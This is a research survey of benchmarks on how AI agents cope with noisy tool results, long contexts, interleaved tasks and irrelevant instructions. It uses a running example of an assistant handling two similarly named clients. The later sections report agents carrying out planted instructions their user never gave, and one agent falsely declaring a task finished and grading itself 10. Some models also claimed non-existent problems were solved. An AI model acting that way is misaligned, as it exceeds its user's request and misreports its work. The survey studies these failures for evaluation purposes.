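| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0 | 51.2 | 84.1 | 52.3 |

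GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.8 points lower with the calculator on clean problems and 13.2 points lower on noisy ones. The gap also narrowed for the other two models, so noise did not cause the penalty for using tools in this experiment. Noise mostly hurt the models when they reasoned without tools, lowering their scores by 3 to 7 points, but they still scored well above their results with tools.

To find out why the tool set-up lowered scores, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added its parts one at a time. Averaged over clean and noisy problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% with plain reasoning and 86.8% when it had to answer in the style of a tool-using agent but had no tool. With a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, it scored 48.8%, and with a working one 76.6%. The researchers attribute the fall from 86.8% to 48.8% to the tool-calling procedure itself. The working calculator made up only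 part of that loss.

That fall probably overstates how much the procedure itself lowers accuracy. The prompt for the tool-using solver requires the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and forbids mental calculation. If the dummy condition used the same prompt, a model that followed it had no permitted way to get the answer. Plain reasoning still does better than a working calculator, and that comparison doesn't have this problem. The tool-using GPT-4.1-mini scored 76.0% with clean evidence throughout, so removing the noise would not have helped much either.

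The results on HotpotQA, where the agent could search and read sentences, are closer to the pattern that Lee and colleagues found. Tools raised Qwen3-32B's score by 0.8 points on clean questions but lowered it by 4.8 points when the distractors were similar facts about other people. On 357 questions, that is three more correct answers in the first condition and 17 fewer in the second. Tools lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.9 points in both conditions.

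The type of tool may matter. A search tool can bring a distractor back into the context and make it look like a finding, while a calculator only works on the numbers it receives. Both papers tested older or smaller models, though, and developers now train models heavily to call tools, so the size of the penalty may be quite different in current agents.

### Distraction and outages in AgentNoiseBench

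Wang and colleagues tested 24 models in February 2026 on tasks with many more steps. They used customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where a simulated user and the agent both act on the same records, tasks such as food delivery and in-store purchases from VitaBench, and two sets of questions that need several searches. They ran each task four times. Noise lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. The drop was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on the search questions.

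Noise in tool results lowered success more than noise in the user's messages did. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 with reasoning solved 81% of clean tasks, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out what a muddled request means, while tool results are its only evidence about the state of the world. On VitaBench, however, the difference was small, and GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks with either kind of noise.

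The 20.8% covers requests with irrelevant details, but also contradictory requests, truncated records and tools that return only an error message, so it does not measure distraction alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mixture in their plain-language summary, which mentions unclear instructions and failing tools. Later work has reused the whole mixture as a single test. For example, *Agent-Reflex* (2026) evaluates trained agents on AgentNoiseBench and lists faulty and incomplete tool results alongside redundant ones.

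The scores for each type of tool noise are more informative. These are plain averages over the 16 models that Wang and colleagues list for the retail tasks:

| Tool result | Average score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | – |
| Redundant information added | 65 | 7 |
| Misleading note added | 52 | 20 |
| False information | 48 | 24 |
| Incomplete information | 39 | 33 |
| Error message only | 32 | 40 |

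Strictly speaking, only the redundant and misleading results are distractors. Redundant text lowered the agents' clean score by about a tenth, and failed tools lowered it by more than half. Failed tools also did more harm in the delivery tasks, where GPT-5.2's score fell from 62.1 to 60.2 with redundant text and to 28.7 with failed tools.

Parts of this breakdown look unreliable. On the in-store tasks, all 16 models score exactly the same with and without redundant text, which is very unlikely if Wang and colleagues ran the two conditions separately. On the airline tasks, redundant text seems to do much more harm, but all 16 models' scores for misleading tool results match their scores for ambiguous user requests almost to the last decimal, so at least one of those columns is probably a copying error. GPT-5.2's clean delivery score is also 51.0 in one table and 62.1 in another. The retail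 figures have none of these problems, and the finding that outages hurt more than clutter also holds on the search questions for most models.

In Wang and colleagues' retail tests, all 17 models listed scored lower with ambiguous user requests than with contradictory ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 73.2 to 55.2 with ambiguous requests, 59.1 with contradictory ones, and 64.8 with requests containing redundant information. These results don't fit the paper's description of contradictory instructions as the most harmful type of user noise overall and ambiguity as fairly mild.

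#### When the noise arrives

Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise appeared, adding it in the early, middle or late stage of each run. Most models did worst when it came in the middle. The researchers suggest that an agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, but in the middle it commits to decisions and mistakes noise for reliable evidence.

A simpler possible explanation is that noise in the middle of a task comes late enough to escape correction and early enough to affect the outcome. If a misleading note reaches Dana's assistant with its first search result, the assistant still has to open the client's thread, which may correct the mistake. If the note arrives after the calendar change, the work is already done. An experiment could separate the two explanations by requiring agents to check the evidence before their final action. If the simpler one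 is right, most of the middle-stage effect should disappear.

#### Reasoning ability and robustness

Wang and colleagues found no close link between reasoning ability and robustness to noise. They also say that reasoning models were less robust than the others in most scenarios, but their main results support this only weakly. Those results include eight models both with and without reasoning. With tool noise on τ²-bench, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their score when they reasoned. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without it. Results on the search questions were mixed, and Qwen3-Max lost more with reasoning.

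On τ²-bench, o3 had the smallest relative loss to tool noise, falling from 0.70 to 0.57. This is a little surprising because Wang and colleagues give o3 as their example of the reference agent for tuning the noise. If they did tune the noise against o3, it should have been especially hard for that model, but whatever else makes o3 robust apparently mattered more.

### Agents released in 2026

The most recent broad comparison of agents comes from October 2026. Xu and colleagues ran ten models on altered versions of office and software tasks, and every model lost some of its score on both benchmarks. The average fall was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, close to what Wang and colleagues had found for older models. Six of the ten models illustrate the range:

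| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 (−6%) | 34.0 | 29.7 (−13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 (−16%) | 32.0 | 28.3 (−12%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 (−4%) | 32.0 | 24.1 (−25%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 (−47%) | 28.0 | 21.4 (−24%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 (−3%) | 32.0 | 23.0 (−28%) |
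| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 (−27%) | 16.0 | 7.1 (−56%) |

The tasks, the alterations and the software around the models all differed between February and October, so agents may have improved even though the averages are similar. In the October test, the three models with the highest general capability scores (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3) lost on average less than half as much as the others. With only ten models, that trend is not statistically significant, and there are large exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4% and the other 47%.

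Some of these percentages are uncertain because each benchmark has only 25 tasks, so one task changes the clean score by four points. Kimi-K3 looks like the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but its clean score of 40 is far below the 68 of its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6. If something unrelated to noise lowered Kimi-K3's clean score, its small fall is weak evidence of robustness.

Like the AgentNoiseBench average, these totals combine distraction with missing and incorrect information. Xu and colleagues' breakdown by type covers only five models, which don't include GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5, so we don't know how much irrelevant text alone lowers those two agents' success.

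In that breakdown, redundant information was the most damaging type on APEX-Agents, although it was the least damaging tool noise in Wang and colleagues' retail tasks. The difference may come from where the text appears. Wang and colleagues' redundant tool results contain extras such as debug entries and timestamps. Xu and colleagues add irrelevant but realistic material to several of the agent's inputs, including the written procedures for its job. An agent has more reason to take a paragraph in its instructions seriously than a debug entry, which it can skip at little risk.

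Noise can also make successful runs use more tokens. Xu and colleagues measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Across all their types of alteration, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average than successful clean runs, and it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median successful run used about the same number of tokens with or without the alterations. A few very long runs caused the increase, so someone who watched a few typical runs would probably have missed it.

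## What happens when several tasks share one long context?

When several threads share a context, an agent has to do more than find a fact in a long text. Suppose Dana's assistant reads the Marlow Foods emails in the morning, spends two hours on the office move and then answers a question about Marlow Floors. Dana then writes, "Now move that meeting to the day they asked for." The assistant has to return to a task it left hours ago, keep the two clients' facts apart, and use the later of the two dates that Marlow Foods has given. Replacing the other work with blank lines would keep the context just as long, but it would remove the second client that the assistant could confuse with the first and the other job that it could carry on with by mistake.

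Interference occurs when material from one thread, or an old version of a fact, disrupts work that needs other information. Researchers borrowed the term from the study of human memory. Some of the resulting errors are easy to recognise, such as moving the meeting to one of the wrong dates. The assistant might also start searching for van prices, which would suggest that it had continued with the office move. A lower pass rate is weaker evidence of interference, because adding threads usually makes the context longer too.

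### Returning to an earlier task

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether agents can resume a job after doing other work. The researchers started with 56 tasks that Claude-based agents had already completed on live websites. One was to find home essentials under $10 on IKEA's website and add three of them to the favourites. A language model split each task into two subtasks, and the researchers checked the splits by hand. The second subtask leaves out something that the agent can only get from the first. In the IKEA task, it mentions the list the agent found earlier but doesn't name the shop.

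Between the two subtasks, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the context reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens in steps of 25,000. Each record contained an earlier agent's thoughts, actions, reflections and web addresses. A language model screened out any task that an agent could reasonably mistake for the first subtask. The researchers then moved the browser to the page where the last inserted task had stopped and gave the agent the second subtask. To pass, the agent had to reach every checkpoint on a fixed list. Tasks had an average of 4.5 checkpoints.

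The four models (Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini) solved roughly 40–50% of the tasks when nothing was inserted, but far fewer when other tasks came in between. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had dropped from 44.4% to 2.7% and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%. The paper's abstract gives the long-context result as less than 10%, which is wrong for o4-mini.

The failure types did not change clearly with length. Over all lengths, the runs ended as follows:

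| Model | Success | Stuck in a loop | Still working at the step limit | Stopped too early | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 31% | 17% | 35% | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 44% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 4 | 27% | 21% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Agents in a loop repeated the same useless action, despite instructions to watch for this and try something else. Agents still working when they reached the limit were often exploring the wrong part of a website, or the wrong website.

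Chung and colleagues also checked whether the agent got back to the right website. GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 72% of runs, Claude 3.7 in 48%, o4-mini in 41% and Llama 4 in 40%. These shares are rough, because o4-mini's success rate is 22% in this breakdown but 34% in the one above. Most of the agents that failed to return carried on with the last inserted task. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a map of Six Flags Mexico would keep searching for restaurants on Yelp. In the worst case, an agent that had to choose tickets from a list of events in Boston ended up on a SoundCloud page for a Selena Gomez song, declared the task finished and gave itself a score of 10.

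This behaviour is good evidence of interference, since an agent that had only forgotten the first subtask would have no particular reason to resume somebody else's search. But the inserted records may have encouraged it. In one published history, the inserted task ends while the agent is still stuck behind a pop-up on a nail salon's website. An agent that sees an unfinished job and an open browser page has some reason to think it should finish the job.

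The size of the drop is harder to interpret because inserting tasks changes the starting page, the length of the context and the number of other threads at once. In the baseline, the browser is still where the first subtask left it, so the agent doesn't have to navigate back. The comparison between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens keeps the starting condition the same, but length and the number of threads still grow together.

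### Using the right version of a fact

Dana's assistant could stay on the right task and still use the wrong date. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NoisyBench, tested this in *MINTEval* with texts in which facts keep changing. The texts come from four sources: simple statements about people and objects from an older dataset called bAbI, long conversations with a user whose preferences shift, successive versions of Wikipedia articles, and the change histories of software projects. The test has 15,600 questions, and a text contains 86 updates on average.

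Some questions ask for the latest value of a fact and others for an earlier one, such as which team an article named as county champion two edits ago. The rest ask the system to put changes in order, count them or combine several. The table shows the first two kinds for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which answered either from the full text or from notes made by MemAgent, a system that reads the text in pieces and keeps rewriting a short memory:

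| Source | Average tokens | Full text: latest value | Full text: earlier value | MemAgent: latest value | MemAgent: earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 300 | 57.4 | 16.1 | 85.7 | 36.0 |
| Software changes | 86,000 | 82.0 | 27.1 | 82.3 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia versions | 195,000 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| Conversations | 274,000 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

The bAbI row is the most useful for separating interference from length, because its texts are shorter than this page. Even when the model could read everything, it found the earlier value only 16.1% of the time, and length can't explain that. Later values of the same fact may have interfered, but the questions also require the model to count back through the updates, which is itself hard. On the Wikipedia questions, accuracy fell as the answer lay further back, but fell less when the text and questions included explicit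 dates, which suggests that models have trouble telling similar versions apart.

The low full-text scores in the other rows have another possible cause. The researchers limited Qwen's context to 65,000 tokens, less than the average length of all three sources, so the model could not read many of the texts in full. The memory systems had a separate problem with old values. Two of them could insert, change or delete notes, but on average 77% of their operations were insertions, and they often added a revised fact as a new note beside the old one. In Dana's case, the assistant would have one note saying that Marlow Foods wants 12 May and another saying 14 May, with nothing to show which came later.

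Lee, Chen and colleagues then inserted one, three or five distractor sentences between the bAbI facts. The distractors were either in-domain, with the same simple form as the facts, or out-of-domain, taken from novels. Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors rose. A system that searched the text for relevant passages did worst with sentences from novels, which it tended to retrieve by mistake. The type of distractor made little difference when a model read the full text or used a memory system called Mem-α.

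This seems to conflict with NoisyBench, where lookalikes did far more damage than random text. But the researchers had removed distractors with the same subject and object as a real fact, so that they wouldn't change the answers. The remaining in-domain sentences had the same form as the evidence but didn't closely match its content. Sentences from novels are also likely to be longer than bAbI facts, so the two types of distractor probably differed in length as well as content.

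### Threads in email and workplace chat

Questions that refer to an earlier message can be as easy for a model as simple ones. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra on 400 questions about real email from the energy company Enron. A hundred of these were "threaded", meaning that they explicitly referred to an earlier message. The model answered 98% of the threaded questions correctly and 93% of the simple ones. The researchers also reworded each question in several styles, for example by making it more indirect or adding chatter. Rewording made 1.88% of the previously correct answers to threaded questions wrong, compared with 1.62% for simple ones. The rate was higher for questions that needed three or more reasoning steps (4.26%) or asked for several things at once (4.08%).

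The result doesn't show that the model could keep a whole inbox of threads apart, because a search program picked only five emails for it to read from inboxes with a median of 273. A threaded question may even be easier, because the mention of an earlier message helps identify the right email. The threads were also in the archive for every question, so there was no version without them.

A better clue comes from 118 cases Chen and colleagues examined in which the search had found the right email but the answer was still wrong. In 24 of these, the model had answered faithfully from one of the other four emails. Dana's assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it moves the meeting to the wrong client's date. The 24 cases may come from only a few questions, because each question appears in up to eleven wordings and most of these errors were on questions the model also got wrong in the original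 wording.

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) is a harder test of workplace threads. To build it, people acting as project leads worked on real research projects over the chat service Slack, with AI agents as their research assistants. The researchers then corrected the messages and rewrote those that sounded artificial. The resulting project histories have 15 channels, about 3,000 messages and 790,000 tokens, and link to code and shared documents. They contain plans that nobody carried out, decisions that someone later changed, and statements that conflict with the code.

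In the 140 tasks, an agent must find facts, summarise work, infer people's roles from their behaviour, or recognise that a question has no valid answer. Across 33 combinations of model and harness, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 80.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 72.7% and GPT-6 Astra 60.5%. Three researchers who had not worked on the benchmark, and who could use AI tools, averaged 84.5%. The 95% interval for their average is 77% to 92%, so it is unclear whether people did better than the best agent.

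Several typical errors involve more than one thread. When asked for the last meeting between two people, an agent may find a date in one channel, check only the messages around it, and miss a later meeting in another channel. Agents also treated to-do lists as proof that the work was done. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked whether a problem with the service OpenRouter was solved. No such problem existed, but the model first replied that the workaround had succeeded and noted only at the end that this was about a different issue, with Grok. GPT-6 Astra left the correction to the end in this way on 25% of the tasks that called for declining to answer, and Opus 5.5 did so on 8%.

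Part of the difficulty is finding messages rather than keeping them apart. Li and colleagues tested seven models with Slack-like search tools and with direct access to the exported files. The average score was 7.9 points higher with the files, although the conversations were the same. The workspace has no version with only the relevant channel, so we can't tell from the scores how much the other fourteen channels lower them.

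### When more context also means more work

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lengthens the context in a more controlled way, by filling the environment with more data. It adapts 15 office tasks, with five random versions of each at seven sizes. Size is the number of tokens in all the tool results that an agent would need to read. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the number of courses, announcements and emails grows.

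| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Every model lost most of its score. The paper's average of 68.1 for Claude leaves out the 256K result. Including that result lowers the average to 60.5, which is still the highest of the seven models tested.

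These falls are too large to blame on the context alone, because a larger environment also holds more records to process. Suppose an agent handles each record correctly 99% of the time, no matter how long its context is. If one mistake fails the task, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.99^n$$

where $n$ is the number of records. That is 90% for 10 records and 37% for 100. The pass rate would collapse without any interference or any harm from length. Some models also ran out of room. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 130,000, and the harness cut off the oldest text beyond that.

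Extra work doesn't explain some of the problems in the runs. One agent searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products read the first 100, found no match and stopped as if it had seen them all. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote down 2.46. Zeng and colleagues also found that agents stopped making more tool calls once the environment passed 96K tokens, although there was still more to read. These problems don't require a second task, since the agents were working on one job with a lot of material.

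### Separating length from distraction

A matched-length control is a version of the task with neutral text of the same length as the distractors. Let $S_0$ be the pass rate on the clean task, $S_N$ the rate with neutral text and $S_D$ the rate with distractors. The total fall then has two parts:

$$S_0 - S_D = (S_0 - S_N) + (S_N - S_D)$$

The drop in score from the clean task to the version with neutral text estimates the harm from length, and the further drop with distractors estimates the extra harm from their content. If a model scores 80% on the clean task, 70% with neutral text and 55% with another client's emails, length accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost and the emails' content for 15. The neutral text needs the same position and number of tokens as the distractors, otherwise the effect of a difference in position or length could be mistaken for an effect of content.

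Length alone can considerably lower a model's accuracy, at least in older models. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and put filler between the evidence and the question. They used essays, then blank spaces, then masked text, which the model can't read. Separately, they asked the models to recite the evidence word for word, to check they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than in the short version.

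Masked filler gives the cleanest result because it adds nothing to read. The only change is that the question comes 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Accuracy still fell on every task:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
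| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Distance between the evidence and the question does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Blank spaces mostly hurt larger models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in school mathematics and 1.0 in general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. Claude was the exception, losing 67.6 points in general knowledge. Its score of 14.6% on these four-option questions is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Claude's results for adding numbers are also identical to those for programming, which looks like a copying error. In the pseudo-word tests, meaningless text did little harm on average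 to newer models.

Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, also reported in 2025 that models become less reliable as their input grows. Its technical report *Context Rot* tested 18 models on simple tasks, keeping each task fixed while varying the length of the input. In one experiment, models answered questions about a user's past chats better when given only the relevant parts than when given the whole history. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the full history also contains other conversations that might distract the model. In another experiment, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. This input contains little to distract the model, but a longer input also requires a longer answer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

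### Which part of the work fails?

A pass rate can also hide which part of a long task went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored the parts separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, received 400 records in sequence. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a short string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including any mistakes, stayed in the context. Serval ran 20 sequences on each of two machines.

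With nothing added, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Recognising duplicates became harder, and on the first machine the error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In the second half, the model missed 25% of the duplicates that came 150 steps after the original, compared with 4% of those that came 5 or 40 steps after it. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times, up from once in the first half. Old codes may have interfered with new ones as they piled up, but time and context length increased along with the number of stored codes.

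Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before every record. The counter failed in all 20 sequences on both machines, and on one of them 63% of lines had the wrong count. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed rare and did not clearly increase, though on one machine the data are consistent with a rise of up to 62%.

The total length of the context doesn't explain why the counter broke. At step 100, a typical prompt had 6,668 tokens with the block and 5,861 without it. Without the block, the context grew far past 6,668 tokens over the next 300 steps, and the counter still worked. In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised one count in the model's history by 10, and all 20 sequences continued from the wrong number. This suggests that the model counts from the value it last wrote, so a block between the last count and the next record could disrupt the counter.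 Even relevant text, a list of the codes already seen, broke the counter in all 20 sequences.

Serval tested a reminder of the correct count against a control of matched length. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block and no reminder, the counter failed in 15 of 20 sequences. It failed in none when an exact reminder came before each record, and in 19 when neutral text with the same number of tokens replaced the reminder, so the extra tokens don't explain the improvement. Serval didn't test neutral text matched in length to the irrelevant block, however, so the experiment can't show whether the block did harm through its content or just by adding tokens.

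These results come from one small model and an artificial task with a very simple count, but office work often involves a similar count. If Dana's assistant assigns desks to forty people while unrelated emails arrive, it might write every name correctly but lose track of how many desks are left.

### Which designs can detect interference?

None of these designs can measure how much of a drop in the pass rate comes from interference between threads. The web-agent study comes closest because its agents visibly carried on with the wrong task, which is evidence that another thread caused those failures. There is similar evidence in individual SlackBench errors, where a model answered with facts about a different issue, and in answers that models took from the wrong Enron email. MINTEval can show confusion between versions of one fact, which is a narrower problem than confusion between tasks.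 LOCA-bench can't separate interference from extra work. Du and colleagues measured the effect of length, and Serval's model had only one task.

To measure interference between threads, a tester would need three versions of Dana's inbox with the same length and the same starting point. Between the Marlow Foods emails and the final request, one would have neutral text, another would have the office move, and the third would have Marlow Floors asking for a different day. A lower pass rate with the office move than with neutral text would show that another task does harm beyond the length it adds, and a further drop with Marlow Floors would show that similarity makes the harm worse. Existing experiments do part of this for single questions by comparing lookalikes with unrelated text at a fixed length. NoisyBench's random chats add other conversations, but the model never has to return to a task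 it had left.

The tester could also vary whether the other thread, the office move, is finished. If agents carry on with the move only when it breaks off halfway, they are distracted because the job is unfinished, and adding a line saying that the van is booked might be enough to keep them on task.

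## Do agents act on instructions their user never gave?

Agents often act on instructions their user never gave when testers try to tempt them, but do so much less often in ordinary programming work. In a benchmark from May 2026, ten agents carried out about 59% of the unneeded instructions they came across. At Google, coding agents acted on about 6% of the old reminders they found in code.

Acting on an instruction the user never gave is a different kind of failure from getting a fact wrong. If Dana's assistant confuses the two clients, the meeting ends up on the wrong day, and a check of the calendar will reveal the error. But suppose the assistant correctly moves the meeting to 14 May, as asked, and also archives the Spring Drafts folder because of a line in the meeting notes. Dana never asked for that, but a grader that checks only the calendar would pass the run.

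### A useful note beside a useless one

The Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB), by Mavali and colleagues, tests whether terminal agents, which type commands into a computer's command line, can use helpful text they find without following unneeded instructions. An agent that obeyed every instruction it found could still do well on an ordinary benchmark, and one that ignored them all could do well on a security test, but neither would do well on TAB.

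The researchers started with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include repairing code repositories and recovering databases. Each task comes with detailed instructions and a program that checks the result. They changed every task in the same way:

1. They removed details from the user's instructions until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task from the instructions alone.
2. They studied how three other agents had solved the original task and picked a file that an agent would naturally read. If there was no suitable file, they altered a common command, such as `ls` or `git`, to print extra text the first time the agent used it.
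3. They put the missing details there. This text is the cue.
4. Beside the cue they put the distractor, a harmless instruction that the task doesn't need. Following it leaves a trace, such as a new file.

In one task, some records are missing from the user's database, and the user wants them in a file. According to the cue, the database's log is corrupted and there are 11 records in total. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to another file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue. Opus skipped the kernel instruction because it was "not from the user". GPT-5.5 treated it as another requirement, and Gemini called it a "secondary task" and planned to do it first.

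The researchers checked that the original solution still worked with the cue in place, and that also following the distractor didn't break it. Four of them reviewed every task, and 60 of the 89 needed at least one revision. They found six tasks that Opus could still solve without the cue. They say they excluded these, but the number of runs they report fits 89 tasks better than 83, so some of the scores probably still include them.

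### Cue utilization and distraction resistance

TAB scores the two abilities separately. Cue utilization, $U$, is how often the agent solves the altered task. It counts only tasks that the agent can solve with the original instructions, and only runs in which the cue appeared in its context. Distraction resistance, $R$, is how often the agent leaves the distractor alone, counting only runs in which the distractor appeared. The task alignment score, $T$, is their product:

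$$U = \Pr(\text{solves altered task} \mid \text{can solve original, cue appeared})$$

$$R = 1 - \Pr(\text{follows distractor} \mid \text{distractor appeared})$$

$$T = U \times R$$

An agent that can't repair a database even with full instructions therefore doesn't lose points for failing to use a cue about it.

GPT-5.5 has a $U$ of 85% and an $R$ of 27%, so its $T$ is 0.85 × 0.27, or 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 is a little worse at using cues, with a $U$ of 77%, but its $R$ is 94%, which gives a $T$ of 72%. The table shows the percentages for these two models and three of the other eight. All ten used the same harness, and each attempted every task three times.

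| Model | Original tasks solved | TAB tasks solved | U | R | T | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 62 | 85 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 56 | 77 | 94 | 72 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 42 | 75 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 35 | 66 | 50 | 33 | 29 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 27 | 72 | 52 | 37 | 29 |

The last column gives the share of runs meeting all the conditions in which the agent both solved the task and left the distractor alone. $T$ doesn't measure this share, because $U$ and $R$ come from different sets of runs. For GPT-5.5, the share is only 16%. In one pass through the benchmark, GPT-5.5 had about 58 qualifying runs and solved the task in about 49, but it left the distractor alone in only about 9 of those 49. Opus had about 57 qualifying runs, solved the task in about 44, and left the distractor alone in about 41.

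### What the pass rate misses

GPT-5.5 solved 62% of the TAB tasks and Opus solved 56%, so GPT-5.5 looks better by pass rate alone. But the pass rate doesn't show whether an agent also followed the distractor, because the researchers made sure that doing so wouldn't break the task.

Both agents solved fewer tasks than with the original instructions. GPT-5.5 lost 11 percentage points and Opus lost 14. The distractors may not explain all of this loss, because the researchers had also hidden a cue the agents needed, and each agent came across it in only 88% of its runs. If an agent always fails without the cue, and is equally likely to find it on every task, missed cues alone would lower GPT-5.5's success rate from 73% to about 64% and Opus's from 70% to about 62%. On these assumptions, missed cues account for most of GPT-5.5's loss and more than half of Opus's.

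Some of the rest may be due to chance, or to cues that the agent found too late to use well. Opus may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers kept removing details until Opus in particular failed, and GPT-5.5 may have been able to guess some of those details. Agents' pass rates on versions of the tasks with the cue but no distractor would show how much the distractor adds. The researchers built such versions to check their tasks but don't report those pass rates.

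The traces that the distractors leave, like the archived folder in Dana's case, are much better evidence of distraction.

### What makes an instruction hard to reject?

Mavali and colleagues wrote three versions of each distractor, which differ in how closely they relate to the task. In one task, the agent has to recover lost changes to a personal website, and every version tells it to save a list of the installed Python packages. The least relevant version cites a general policy on software packages. The next mentions troubleshooting in "this web application repository". The closest presents the list as a way to help restore the recent edits, which is the agent's task.

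MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the least relevant distractors, 68% of the moderately relevant ones and 50% of the most relevant ones. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. The action was the same in all three versions of the website example, so the stated reason seems to have made the difference, although the versions also vary in length and tone. The main TAB scores all come from the most relevant version, which helps explain why most of them are low.

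A useful cue nearby also makes a distractor harder to reject. When the researchers removed the cue, MiniMax and Qwen followed the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points less often. With the middle version, Qwen resisted 76% of distractors without a cue beside them and 57% with one. The researchers suggest that the useful text makes the distractor more credible. A simpler possibility is that an agent reads a note more carefully once it has found something it needs there. Either way, a test that puts distractors in files with nothing useful in them will probably make agents look more resistant than they would be in a real project.

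Where a distractor appeared mattered less, except when it was in a binary file. Across all ten models, agents followed 66% of the distractors in command output, 53% in code comments and 73% in data files, but only 11% in images, videos and other binary files. The researchers suspect that the models couldn't reliably read these files. The distractors' locations varied by task, so the smaller gaps may just reflect differences between the tasks.

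### Old reminders in Google's code

TAB's distractors are artificial, but real code is full of notes about other work. Programmers often mark unfinished work with a "TODO" comment that gives a bug report's number, and many of these comments stay in the code long after the bug is fixed. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) used these comments to measure distraction in the coding agents that Google's engineers use. The data cover thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of agent steps.

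A session counted as exposed if the agent read a file with a TODO or FIXME comment that linked to a bug. Any later action aimed at that bug, such as looking it up or editing code to fix it, counted as an unprompted detour if the developer's request hadn't mentioned the bug. The bug's current status showed whether it still needed fixing.

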